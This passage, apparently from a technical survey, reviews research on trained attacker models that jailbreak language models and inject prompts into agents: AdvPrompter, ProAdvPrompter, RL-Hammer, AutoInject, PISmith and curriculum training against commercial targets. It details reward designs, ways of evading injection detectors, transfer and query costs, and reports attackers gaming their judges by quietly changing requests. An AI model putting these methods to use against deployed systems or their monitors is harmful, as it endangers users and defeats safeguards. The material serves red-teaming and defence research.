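Still, training requires the target's probability for a text the trainer chooses, "Sure, here is a tutorial on", which many commercial interfaces don't provide. An interface that reports probabilities only for the words the model generated, or for a handful of likely alternatives, isn't enough. Training also takes many queries. A full-length suffix takes 5,616 evaluations of the target, and ten passes over 312 requests take up to 17.5 million. This is feasible on one's own machines, where the target can process candidates in large batches, but it would be slow, costly and conspicuous through someone else's service. Paulus and colleagues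 therefore attacked closed models by training on an open one and hoping the suffixes would also work on the closed ones.

Training the attacker also requires more than supervised fine-tuning. A closed fine-tuning service could handle the imitation step, but the search needs 48 proposals for each next token from the latest version of the attacker, and this repeats 390 times. The researchers who trained a persuasive paraphraser through OpenAI's fine-tuning service avoided this by gathering all their examples beforehand.

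### Results on open targets

Paulus and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and held out 104 for testing. The table gives the success rates on those 104 as ASR@10 / ASR@1, in percent. A warm-started attacker first trains on suffixes that the search found against Vicuna-13b, then trains as normal.

| Target | AdvPrompter | With warm start | GCG, universal | AutoDAN, universal |
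|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 87.5 / 33.4 | 85.6 / 35.6 | 82.7 / 36.7 | 84.9 / 63.2 |
| Vicuna-13b | 67.5 / 19.5 | 74.7 / 23.1 | 81.2 / 29.4 | 78.4 / 23.1 |
| Mistral-7b | 96.1 / 54.3 | 95.9 / 58.7 | 99.0 / 46.2 | 86.5 / 51.9 |
| Falcon-7b | 98.1 / 78.8 | 98.3 / 79.1 | 90.2 / 58.5 | 90.3 / 60.8 |
| Pythia-12b | 100.0 / 80.3 | 100.0 / 84.6 | 100.0 / 96.8 | 100.0 / 96.4 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 7.7 / 1.0 | 46.1 / 12.5 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 |

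AdvPrompter isn't consistently better than a universal suffix. On Vicuna-7b, a single AutoDAN suffix added to every request works almost twice as often as one of AdvPrompter's. On Vicuna-13b, both older methods do at least as well with one attempt and better with ten. Paulus and colleagues called the results "state-of-the-art" in the 2024 abstract but "highly competitive" in the version published in 2025, which fits the table better.

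AdvPrompter needs almost no extra compute for each additional attempt, so it makes sense to allow it ten attempts per request, as ASR@10 does. But some of the gain from repeated attempts has little to do with training. When Paulus and colleagues had Llama-2-7b continue the requests without AdvPrompter training, its success rate also rose steadily with the number of attempts. Almost any continuation sometimes gets past a weakly trained target.

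A suffix found by a separate search for each request is far more likely to work than one generated by AdvPrompter. On the training requests for Vicuna-7b, GCG's individual searches succeeded 99.1% of the time, while AdvPrompter succeeded 56.7% of the time with one attempt and 93.3% with ten. AdvPrompter's single-attempt rate fell to 33.4% on the test requests, so part of what it had learned applied only to the requests it trained on.

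Llama-2-7b-chat is the most informative target because it had the most thorough safety training. Without a warm start, AdvPrompter succeeded on about eight of the 104 requests within ten attempts, an ASR@10 of 7.7%. The search can only choose among tokens that the attacker proposes, so if none of them work against a hard target, it produces no good examples for the attacker to learn from. A warm start, which first trains the attacker on what works against an easier model, raises ASR@10 to 46.1%.

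### Refusal phrases and false successes

All these numbers come from the default judge, which searches for refusal phrases and can both miss real jailbreaks and count harmless replies as jailbreaks. In one example from Paulus and colleagues, the reply opens with "I'm sorry" but then gives the harmful instructions, and the judge marked the attack as a failure. In another, the suffix changed a request for help with cyberbullying into one for help with recognising cyberbullying. The target gave a helpful, harmless answer, which the judge counted as a jailbreak.

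They therefore rescored two targets with StrongREJECT, in which GPT-4 reads the request and the reply and gives a score from 0 to 1. A harmful answer in the form of a joke or story gets about 0.5. The figures below are averages of each request's best score, multiplied by 100, so they are not exactly percentages of requests.

| Target and method | Refusal phrases, 10 attempts / 1 attempt | StrongREJECT, 10 attempts / 1 attempt |
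|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b, AdvPrompter | 87.5 / 33.4 | 72.8 / 22.7 |
| Vicuna-7b, AutoDAN | 84.9 / 63.2 | 71.7 / 51.7 |
| Vicuna-7b, GCG | 82.7 / 36.7 | 69.0 / 46.0 |
| Mistral-7b, AdvPrompter | 96.1 / 54.3 | 85.5 / 35.1 |
| Mistral-7b, AutoDAN | 86.5 / 51.9 | 71.3 / 23.4 |
| Mistral-7b, GCG | 99.0 / 46.2 | 89.3 / 41.4 |

Paulus and colleagues conclude that scores drop by 10–15% under StrongREJECT and that the order of the methods stays the same. The order does hold with ten attempts, but with one attempt on Mistral-7b, AdvPrompter ranks first by refusal phrases and GCG ranks first by StrongREJECT. With one attempt on Vicuna-7b, switching from refusal phrases to StrongREJECT raises GCG's score from 36.7 to 46.0 and lowers AdvPrompter's by a third. Judging by refusal phrases therefore favours AdvPrompter in particular.

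Di, He and colleagues (2025) give a likely reason in *ProAdvPrompter*. They found that AdvPrompter often learns to add harmless text that changes what the request means. In their example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial becomes a request for a "bomb pop cake" recipe, and the target supplies one. Neither term of the loss discourages this, because the suffix reads naturally and the target is very likely to begin with "Sure, here is". The attacker is exploiting its training signal, much as the attackers in the previous experiments exploited their toxicity classifiers.

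Di and colleagues also tested a fixed, handwritten template that wraps the request and specifies the kind of answer wanted. When success was judged by checking responses for refusal phrases, the template alone succeeded on 99–100% of requests against Vicuna-7b, Vicuna-13b and Mistral-7b. Since a fixed template does this well, high scores on these three models are weak evidence that a trained attacker is good.

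### Transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

To test closed models, Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13b and sent its suffixes to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They did the same with universal suffixes from GCG and AutoDAN. On both OpenAI models, AdvPrompter did better than the other methods with one attempt, and the gap widened with ten. This is the best evidence for adapting a suffix to the request, because a universal suffix tuned to one model's quirks often has no effect on another, whereas a natural-sounding reframing may work on both.

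The paper includes four of GPT-4's replies, and only one, a fake news article about an invented politician, comes close to fulfilling the request. When asked for a computer virus, GPT-4 wrote the opening of a short story about a company whose systems catch one. It answered a request for a defamatory letter with mock-Shakespearean verse that explicitly declines to name anybody, and a request for a website that helps students cheat with a list of one-line descriptions of such websites. The default judge counts all four replies as successes because none contains a refusal phrase. AdvPrompter got GPT-4 to stop refusing, but these examples don't show that it could extract anything dangerous.

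### Tests by other researchers

Chu and colleagues tested AdvPrompter and 16 other attacks on the same 160 questions, using one prompt per question and GPT-4 as the judge. To count as a success, a reply had to add something beyond the question, contain the information the attacker wanted and include at least some of the requested content. GPT-4's judgments matched human labels for about 95% of 640 sampled replies.

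AdvPrompter succeeded 34% of the time on average across five models (58% on Vicuna, 50% on ChatGLM3, 32% on Llama 2, 15% on Llama 3 and 17% on Llama 3.1). Asking the same models the questions directly, with no attack, succeeded about 40% of the time. PAIR, which doesn't train its attacker, averaged 53%.

This result doesn't settle how well the method works, for two reasons. First, Chu and colleagues used a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama as the attacker instead of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and they suspect that it did worse because of its size and because their questions differed from its training data. Second, many of their questions are ones that models readily answer without an attack, and adding a suffix can only make those answers less likely. For example, questions about political activities and adult content succeeded more than 80% of the time without an attack, compared with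 about 8% for questions about terrorism.

But the results on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are hard to explain without the problem Di and colleagues describe. Both models answered 39% of the questions without suffixes and less than half as many with AdvPrompter's suffixes. If the suffixes had only failed to help, the rate would have stayed about the same. They must have changed many of the questions, so that the target either answered a different question or refused.

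### When training pays for itself

Training AdvPrompter against a 7-billion-parameter target took 16 hours and 12 minutes on two A100 graphics processors. GCG and AutoDAN took between 20.6 and 22.9 minutes to search for a suffix for one request. Training therefore takes as much elapsed time as 42 to 47 searches, after which the trained attacker writes each suffix in a second or two. The often-quoted "800 times faster" figure compares that second or two with a complete search and excludes training time.

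The break-even point depends on the hardware, which Paulus and colleagues report for training but not for the searches. If each search ran on a single A100, training used twice as many GPUs, and the break-even point moves to between 85 and 94 requests.

Timings from Chu and colleagues give a second estimate. For 160 questions, GCG took 2,162 minutes and AdvPrompter took 1,324, including about 40 to write the prompts. At those rates, AdvPrompter takes less total time after about 97 questions. GCG succeeded more often (57% against 34%), so at 160 questions both methods took roughly 24 minutes per success. For several thousand questions, AdvPrompter would take far less time per success, even with its lower success rate.

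Finding a universal suffix took about six hours, less than half of AdvPrompter's training time, and the suffix can then be reused on any number of requests without further optimization. On Vicuna-7b, AutoDAN's universal suffix was also the better choice for a single attempt. AdvPrompter is worthwhile when the user wants many different prompts for each request, since ten universal suffixes would take around 60 hours to find.

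AdvPrompter's training includes 3,120 searches and takes an average of under 19 seconds per search, including fine-tuning. If the hardware is comparable, its search is dozens of times faster than AutoDAN's. Someone with only a few hundred fixed requests could keep the suffixes found for them during training. The trained model is useful for requests that nobody has thought of yet, or when a developer needs thousands of examples to train a defence.

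### Training the target to resist

Paulus and colleagues had AdvPrompter write 2,000 adversarial prompts, paired each one with a refusal, and fine-tuned the target on the pairs for a single pass, again with LoRA. The share of validation requests on which AdvPrompter succeeded at least once in six attempts then dropped from 93.3% (97 of 104) to 1.9% (2 of 104) on Mistral-7b, and from 81.8% to 3.8% on Vicuna-7b.

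Those numbers come from an attacker that was not retrained after the target changed. When Paulus and colleagues resumed AdvPrompter's training against the fine-tuned targets, it recovered to about a third of its original single-attempt success rate. Fine-tuning made the models harder to attack, but most of their apparent near-immunity came from testing them with old suffixes. Developers who train a model on an attacker's output should therefore retrain the attacker before measuring the model's robustness. Paulus and colleagues ran only one such cycle, while later systems alternate between training the attacker and the target.

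They also report that the defence did the targets almost no harm, because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. But MMLU doesn't measure the most likely side effect, which is refusing harmless requests. All 2,000 training examples taught the target to refuse, and many of AdvPrompter's suffixes are ordinary phrases about word counts, stories and examples. A target could learn to refuse harmless requests that contain such phrases and still answer MMLU questions correctly. The experiment also didn't include other kinds of attack, such as GCG, so it is unclear how far the protection extends beyond AdvPrompter's style.

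### Other suffix generators

AmpleGCG, which Liao and Sun published in the same month as AdvPrompter, trains a model on suffixes found by GCG. A GCG search passes through many successful suffixes before it settles on one, and AmpleGCG uses all of them. The resulting model writes suffixes quickly, but they are as unreadable as GCG's, and collecting the training examples requires gradients from an open-weights target.

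*Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADV-LLM, an attacker that does not need those gradients. It writes suffixes, trains on the ones that succeed, and repeats this with the improved model. Although it was trained only against Llama 3, it succeeded on 99% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 49% against GPT-4.

ProAdvPrompter combines the two ideas. It begins with AdvPrompter's search, using the handwritten template to stop the suffixes from changing the request. In a second stage, the attacker writes several complete suffixes for each request, the target replies, and a judge selects the successful ones for the next round of fine-tuning. A filter drops requests that already have many successful suffixes, so training concentrates on the harder ones. Di and colleagues report an ASR@10 of 99.7% on Llama-2-7b-chat and 97.1% on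 Llama-3-8B, roughly double what earlier trained attackers achieved, though the template must account for some of the improvement. The second stage uses only the target's text, so it would also work on a closed model.

*KDA* (2025) describes an attacker model trained on prompts produced by several existing attack methods. The model succeeded on 88.5% of HarmBench's standard requests against Llama-2-7b-chat and on all of them against Vicuna, Qwen and Mistral models. The researchers announced that they would release both the model and its training set, which would save others the resource-intensive part of the work. Training on a finished set of attacks is also the simplest approach to run through a fine-tuning service, if the service accepts the data.

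Reinforcement learning, which failed for AdvPrompter, has since worked for suffixes. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses it to train a model that writes suffixes for prompt injections. For comparison, the researchers kept the same scoring but replaced the trained model with random search, which changed 30% of the best suffix's tokens at each step and kept any improvement. The trained model did better, and the researchers attribute this to its ability to write coherent text, whereas random changes produce gibberish.

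## RL-Hammer: reinforcement learning against models that rarely fail

Without a warm start, AdvPrompter made little progress against Llama-2-7b-chat because so few of the suffixes it tried worked. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, since it reinforces the attacks that succeed and the attacker learns nothing when every attack fails. This problem, called sparse reward, gets worse as developers make their models harder to attack.

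RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues published in October 2025, addresses this problem for prompt injection. It trains a small open-weights attacker against commercial models and needs no examples of successful attacks to start.

### How GRPO learns from a group of attacks

RL-Hammer uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in its work on mathematical reasoning. PPO, the algorithm Hong and colleagues used, needs a second model to estimate how much reward the attacker can expect. GRPO does without one. It samples several attacks for the same goal and compares each with the rest. If a group of G attacks earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attack i is

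$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes eight injections for one goal and the target follows one of them. That injection gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The success has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about 2.65, and each failure has about −0.38. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. A rare success therefore has a much stronger effect on the attacker than a common one.

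If all eight attacks fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the probability that a group contains both outcomes. If each attack on a goal succeeds with probability s, it is

$$1 - (1-s)^G - s^G.$$

In a group of eight attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57% when each attack's success rate, s, is 10%, 7.7% when s is 1%, and 0.8% when s is 0.1%. Wen and colleagues' settings (310 training goals, eight attacks per goal and 40 passes through the data) produce 12,400 groups. If s were 0.1%, the attacker would learn from only about 99 of them.

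Larger groups help, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods. But if each attack has a 0.1% chance of success, a group would need 693 attacks to have a 50% chance of containing at least one success.

### Three changes to the training

Ordinary GRPO succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with no special defence against injections. Its success rate stayed near zero against commercial or specially defended models. Wen and colleagues made three changes.

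RL-Hammer removes the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point during training. The penalty helps preserve a model's general abilities, but an attacker doesn't need those. In tests, the attacker's reward came close to the maximum without the penalty and was clearly lower with a penalty weight of just 0.01. Removing the penalty also saves memory, since the trainer no longer has to run the original model alongside the attacker.

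RL-Hammer also trains the attacker against an easy target and a robust one at the same time. An attack earns half a point for each target it works on. Suppose that, of eight attacks, one works on both targets, four work only on the easy one and three work on neither. The three kinds of attack then get advantages of 1.89, 0.38 and −1.13. Even if no attack works on the robust target, the attacker can still learn from the group as long as some attacks, but not all, work on the easy one.

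Training on the easy target first and then switching to the robust one didn't work. An attacker trained against a small Llama model earned almost no reward against GPT-4o, even as it continued training against GPT-4o. But partway through training on an easy model, the attacker occasionally found strategies that also worked on a robust one. Training on both targets at once gives such a strategy an extra half point of reward as soon as it appears. In the ablation, training on the robust target alone left the reward near zero, while joint training eventually earned high rewards on both targets. An all-or-nothing reward slowed learning and made the final attacker much weaker.

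Finally, the attacker had to put its injection between two markers, and it earned a reward only if the attack succeeded and followed this format. Without this rule, attacks became very long and repetitive, and some turned into gibberish.

Wen and colleagues also tried a separate bonus for correct formatting, but even when the bonus was small, the attacker learned the format and neglected the attack. This happened because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies even small differences in reward. If all eight attacks in a group fail but four receive a formatting bonus of 0.01, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, just as if four attacks had succeeded.

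### Success rates on open and commercial targets

The attacker was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with LoRA on one server of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The main benchmark, InjecAgent, simulates an agent that reads an injected instruction in a tool's output. Code checks whether the agent takes the action the attacker wanted, with the right details. There were 100 test goals, so each percentage point is one goal.

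The table gives success rates in percent. "Best earlier attack" is the highest rate among two handwritten prompts, the untrained attacker and, on some targets, GCG. The last column is for an attacker trained only against two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Meta-SecAlign-8B. Meta trained the SecAlign models to ignore injected instructions.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Trained against this target | Best attacker trained against other targets | Trained only against open models |
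|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46 | 100 | – | – |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 21 | 98 | 43 | – |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5 | – | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | – | 97 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 98 | 63 | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 72 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5 | 92 | 56 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 83 | 36 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 77 | 38 | 11 |

Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer succeeds at least 80% of the time against every target, but they report lower rates for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The GPT-5 attacker also trained against GPT-5-mini but succeeded against it only 29% of the time. An attacker that works on the stronger of two models may therefore do badly on the weaker one, even after training against both.

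InjecAgent favours the attacker because it gives the agent only the tool the user needs and the tool the attacker wants it to use. AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark, gives the agent every tool in a simulated workplace. There, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' limited competence accounts for much of the drop. When the attacker's instructions were given as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o carried out only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%.

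The method also works for jailbreaks. On the AdvBench split that Paulus and colleagues used, a trained classifier marked 99% of attacks on GPT-4o and 97% of those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as successful. Jailbreak-R1, an earlier attacker trained first on curated examples and then with reinforcement learning, reached 47% and 3% with ten attempts per request.

### Detectors and diversity

Some developers place a detector in front of the model to scan incoming text for injections. Wen and colleagues tested four detectors against RL-Hammer's attacks. A perplexity filter caught none, two classifiers trained to recognise injections caught 16% and 17%, and GPT-4o-mini, instructed to look for injections, caught 85%. After they added a reward for evading GPT-4o-mini, none of the four detectors caught any attacks, and the attacks still succeeded 97% of the time.

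The zero for GPT-4o-mini is expected because the attacker had trained on its verdicts. The zeros for the two classifiers are more informative because neither contributed to the reward. However, the baseline success rates in this test match those for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the easiest target, so it is unclear whether a single attacker could both evade the detectors and defeat a model such as GPT-5.

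Each training run tends to settle on a single pattern. One attacker wrapped every goal in the same polite sentences, so a user could reuse them as a template without the model. Runs with different random seeds settled on different patterns. Rewarding diversity raised the diversity scores, but the changes were mostly superficial, as they were with earlier attackers. Examples include altered capitalisation and an irrelevant question at the start.

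### Giving failures different scores

Joint training gets around sparse reward by using the reward signal from an easier model. Another approach is to measure how close a failed attack came to working. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that with only a yes-or-no score, an optimiser can't measure progress and does little more than random search.

These researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also trained attackers with GRPO. Their reward used the probability that the target assigned to the attacker's desired text, which rises before the target produces that text. One of these attackers succeeded 98% of the time against a defence that adds a protective prompt. However, this method requires gray-box access, and the attacker can exploit the score. Against another defence, an attacker learned that repeating a string many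 times made the target more likely to echo it, which scored highly but revealed little about the defence.

*Learning to Inject* (February 2026) describes AutoInject, which gets a graded score without the target's probabilities. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model writes suffixes of up to 30 tokens for an injection. GPT-4o-mini compares each new suffix with the best one so far and judges which is more likely to succeed. The probability it assigns to the new suffix, r_pref, becomes part of the reward:

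$$R = 0.7\,r_{\text{attack}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{user task}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{pref}}.$$

The other two scores record whether the target carried out the injected instruction and whether it also completed the user's task. The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 halfway through the query budget, by which time the attacker should be learning from real successes.

If all eight attacks in a group fail, GPT-4o-mini's comparisons still give them different scores, and GRPO magnifies the differences. The same mechanism made the formatting bonus harmful. It helps here only to the extent that the comparisons rank suffixes higher when they are closer to working.

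Its guesses do seem to help on harder targets. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, AutoInject succeeded 36.6% of the time against GPT-5-nano. The rate fell to 25.0% without the comparisons, 19.4% with the comparisons but no updates to the generator's weights, and 17.4% with neither. Against GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker target, the full method reached 97.7%, but the version with neither still reached 90.5%.

That last figure is high because AutoInject trains separately on each combination of a user task and an injected task, using up to 260 queries to the target. Its success rates therefore reflect many tries, which are nearly enough on their own to succeed against a weak target. AutoInject is more like AdvPrompter's search than the trained attacker AdvPrompter produces.

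On the full AgentDojo benchmark, which has 949 such combinations, AutoInject succeeded 58.0% of the time against Gemini-2.5-Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best handwritten template. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the figures were 39.6% and 8.0%. On the 32 hardest combinations, AutoInject succeeded seven times against Meta-SecAlign-70B, while the best template succeeded once.

It is less clear how much the suffixes contribute, because the main text and the appendix differ on which fixed template they are appended to. In the main text, it is the template that succeeds 0.5% of the time on Gemini-2.5-Flash by itself, but in the appendix it is the one that succeeds 23.6% of the time.

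### Making more of rare successes

*PISmith* (March 2026) keeps the yes-or-no reward and changes what GRPO does with it. Its attacker is Qwen3-4B, half the size of RL-Hammer's.

To keep the attacker exploring, PISmith replaces the KL penalty with a reward for randomness in the attacker's output. The reward's weight is 0.01 when every attack fails and drops to 0.001 once half of them succeed. The reward switches off when the output is already random enough, because more randomness would produce gibberish.

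The other change multiplies the advantage of successful attacks by up to five when they are rare. When one attack in eight succeeds, the multiplier is 4, which raises that attack's advantage from 2.65 to 10.6 and leaves each failure at −0.38. It makes sense to give successes more weight because a success reveals a weakness, while a failure shows only that one wording didn't work.

The researchers trained attackers against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested them on 13 datasets, including some with long documents and search results.

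| Training method | Success with one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

PISmith's single-attempt success rate fell to 57% without the extra weight on successes and to 9% without the reward for randomness. The extra weight therefore helps little unless the attacker keeps exploring long enough to find successes.

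On InjecAgent, RL-Hammer's own benchmark, the gap was much smaller. PISmith succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-5-nano and RL-Hammer 86%, and both were close to 100% against Meta-SecAlign-8B. In both of these tests, the researchers told the attackers in their instructions what kind of disguise to use. Every trained attacker got the same advice, so the comparison is fair, but the advice led to some of the early successes that training built on.

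AutoInject and PISmith both use AgentDojo, so their results can be roughly compared. The two papers report nearly identical rates for the best handwritten template, which suggests that their tests are similar.

| Target | Best template | AutoInject, up to 260 queries | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 50% | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 48% | 64% | 81% |
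| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 11% | 24% | 38% |

PISmith does better with one attempt than AutoInject with up to 260 queries. PISmith's attacker was larger and could write the whole injection rather than a short suffix. About 30% of PISmith's test cases were also in its training data, though AutoInject trains on every case it attacks. Adding more varied training tasks raised PISmith's success rates on GPT-5-nano to 52% and 75%, so narrow training data had limited its performance.

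Researchers who build defences now use PISmith to test them. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents a way to train models to resist injections, reports training a separate PISmith attacker against each defence it compares.

### When every attack fails

PISmith learns more from rare successes by multiplying their advantages, but it can't learn when every attack fails, because the advantages are then all zero. By September 2026, attacks on the newest commercial models were failing this consistently. Yin, who also led the work on PISmith, and colleagues trained RL-Hammer and PISmith attackers against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. Neither method produced a successful attack on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 test cases.

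They solved this with a curriculum, training one attacker against increasingly robust targets. The stages all used PISmith and differed only in the target, and the choice of targets turned out to be critical.

| Targets, in order | Tested on | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
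| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

A stage works only if the attacker can already beat the next target occasionally. Yin and colleagues check this before each stage by running the current attacker against the next target without training it. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano failed against Terra in all 1,800 attempts. After further training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough to begin training against Terra. Those successes came from only 6.1% of the tasks. If every task had been equally vulnerable, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one success on about 17% of them. The attacker therefore improved from 6% to 45% by first learning from a small number of vulnerable tasks.

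The paper's examples suggest why training against GPT-4o-mini prepared the attacker so badly for harder targets. The attacker learned to order the agent to abandon the user's task, which robust models are trained to resist. When trained against GPT-5-nano, it instead learned to present the injected task as part of what the user wanted, and it kept refining this approach in later stages.

This also complicates Wen and colleagues' finding that training on an easy target first doesn't work. It can work if the easier target is still hard enough to teach the right tactics. But RL-Hammer's failure here doesn't show that joint training is worse than a curriculum, because its easy target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Yin and colleagues didn't try joint training with GPT-5-nano instead.

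### Open attacker weights, closed targets

RL-Hammer, AutoInject, PISmith and the curriculum all use open weights for the attacker and need only black-box access to the target. Of their techniques, joint training, the format rule and AutoInject's comparisons affect only the reward, so they would work with any GRPO implementation that accepts a custom scoring function. Removing the KL penalty, rewarding randomness and giving successes extra weight change the loss, so they require either control of the training code or a setting for each change. AutoInject shows that removing the KL penalty isn't always necessary. It kept the penalty at a weight of 1 against commercial targets, though it trained for only a few dozen steps at a time.

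### What the queries cost

Each attack in training requires at least one query to the target, and Wen and colleagues' settings imply 99,200 attacks on the commercial model in a full run. AdvPrompter's search can take 17.5 million evaluations, more than 100 times as many. This difference is a large part of why training directly against a commercial model is practical.

The paper gives no price, but 99,200 queries would cost about $500 at half a cent each, or about $5,000 at five cents. Agents that take many steps or reason at length cost more because they process more text per query. Wen and colleagues say training is costly mainly because of these queries, and they warn that a provider may detect the large number of attacks and ban the account.

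PISmith used 15,000 queries against Meta-SecAlign-8B, compared with a reported 30,000 for RL-Hammer. But half of RL-Hammer's queries went to the easy target, an open model that a trainer can run locally, so both methods sent 15,000 queries to the defended model.

AutoInject's budget of 260 queries applies to each combination of tasks, so covering all 949 could take almost 247,000 queries for one target. Because of the cost, the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only the 144 banking combinations. AutoInject succeeded on 12.6% of them, compared with 5.7% for the best template. Each 260-query run took about an hour and a half, most of it spent waiting for the target to respond.

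Cost also kept Yin and colleagues from training against the next target in the curriculum, GPT-5.6-Sol, which was the most robust model in its family and considerably more expensive to query than Terra. The attacker trained against Terra already succeeded against Sol in 2.9% of attempts, a higher starting rate than it had needed for Terra.

### Attacking without querying the target

A trainer can avoid these costs by training on other models and hoping that the attacks transfer, but the success rate can fall sharply. When Wen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer directly against six commercial models, the average success rate on those models was 86%. The attacker trained only on Llama and Meta-SecAlign-8B averaged 10.5% on the same six. It did best on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 36%, and never succeeded against GPT-5.

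Attacks transferred best between closely related models, such as the two sizes of Meta-SecAlign, but model family did not reliably predict transfer. The attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5, while the one trained on GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time against Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash.

*Learning to Inject* reports better transfer for AutoInject than for RL-Hammer. With GPT-5-nano as the training target, AutoInject's suffixes succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-4o-mini on eight test combinations, compared with 25% for RL-Hammer. Against Gemini-2.5-Flash, the rates were 56% and 0%. But the researchers gave RL-Hammer only 3,900 training queries for 114 tasks, about a tenth of what Wen and colleagues' settings imply for that many tasks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a fully trained RL-Hammer attacker would transfer.

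Training against a strong target seems to make an attacker more likely to succeed against other models. Yin and colleagues tried their Terra attacker on six models it had never trained against. Its success rate within ten attempts ranged from 22% of test cases on Gemini-3.6-Flash to 95% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and was 47% on the newer GPT-6-Luna. The attacker also reached 87% on a Qwen model with the SecOPD defence. The untrained attacker scored zero on five of the six models and 0.2% on the other, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2.

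Transfer can also reduce the amount of later training needed by providing the first successes. Against Muse-Spark-1.2, the Terra attacker began with a 35.5% success rate within ten attempts, and one more stage of training raised this to 82.3%. The resulting attacker then reached 73.9% on Muse-Spark-1.3 without training against it, although Meta had described that model as more resistant to prompt injection.

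## Trained attackers on new goals and new targets, and against untrained ones

Yin and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra, and it also succeeded against six models it had never attacked. This suggests that an attacker can learn more than the flaws specific to the model it trains against, although every task in that work was a prompt injection. A developer who wants to check for a new kind of failure needs an attacker that can pursue goals it wasn't trained on. Training is also worthwhile only if the trained attacker outperforms a strong model given good instructions but no attack training.

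### From insults to malware

Padmakumar and colleagues took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. Garak's detectors, many of them simple text patterns, check whether a reply contains a particular kind of unwanted content. Most of the 15 training goals concern offensive material such as insults, slurs and threats, though the list also includes Windows 10 product keys. The six listed held-out goals all involve code or control characters. They include malware, an exploit for a web template engine, and programs that import packages that don't exist. (Imports of this kind are dangerous because someone can publish malicious code under the invented name.)

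During training, the reward came from a judge with rubrics. The researchers used garak's detectors only to score the held-out goals, so the held-out test changed both the goal and the judge. The table gives average success rates against two targets, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

| Attacker | Training goals | Held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained against Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 29.4% |
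| Qwen3-8B, trained against a copy of itself | – | 37.8% |

Training helped on new goals, but much less than on familiar ones. The first trained attacker gained 51 percentage points on its training goals and 8.5 on the held-out ones. The second gained 17 on the held-out goals, but the first did better on the validation set, so a developer would have had no reason to choose the second beforehand. Both targets were also used in training, so the experiment gives stronger evidence about new goals than about new models. Each result comes from a single run.

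Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the data, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier, which suggests that the attacker was specialising.

On a few held-out goals, both the trained and the untrained attackers scored zero. The instructions for these goals no longer matched what the detectors looked for. For one goal, the attacker was supposed to make the target leak personal data through the web address of an image, but its instructions didn't make clear that the reply had to contain an image.

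The detectors are also crude. The one for malware checks only whether the reply contains code, and it misses some languages, including PowerShell. In an early pilot, Padmakumar and colleagues used such detectors as the reward and trained on one goal at a time. The malware attacker learned to ask vaguely for a "script for security purposes", which was enough to get code and earn the reward. The researchers found no significant cheating of this kind once they switched to many goals and a judge with rubrics.

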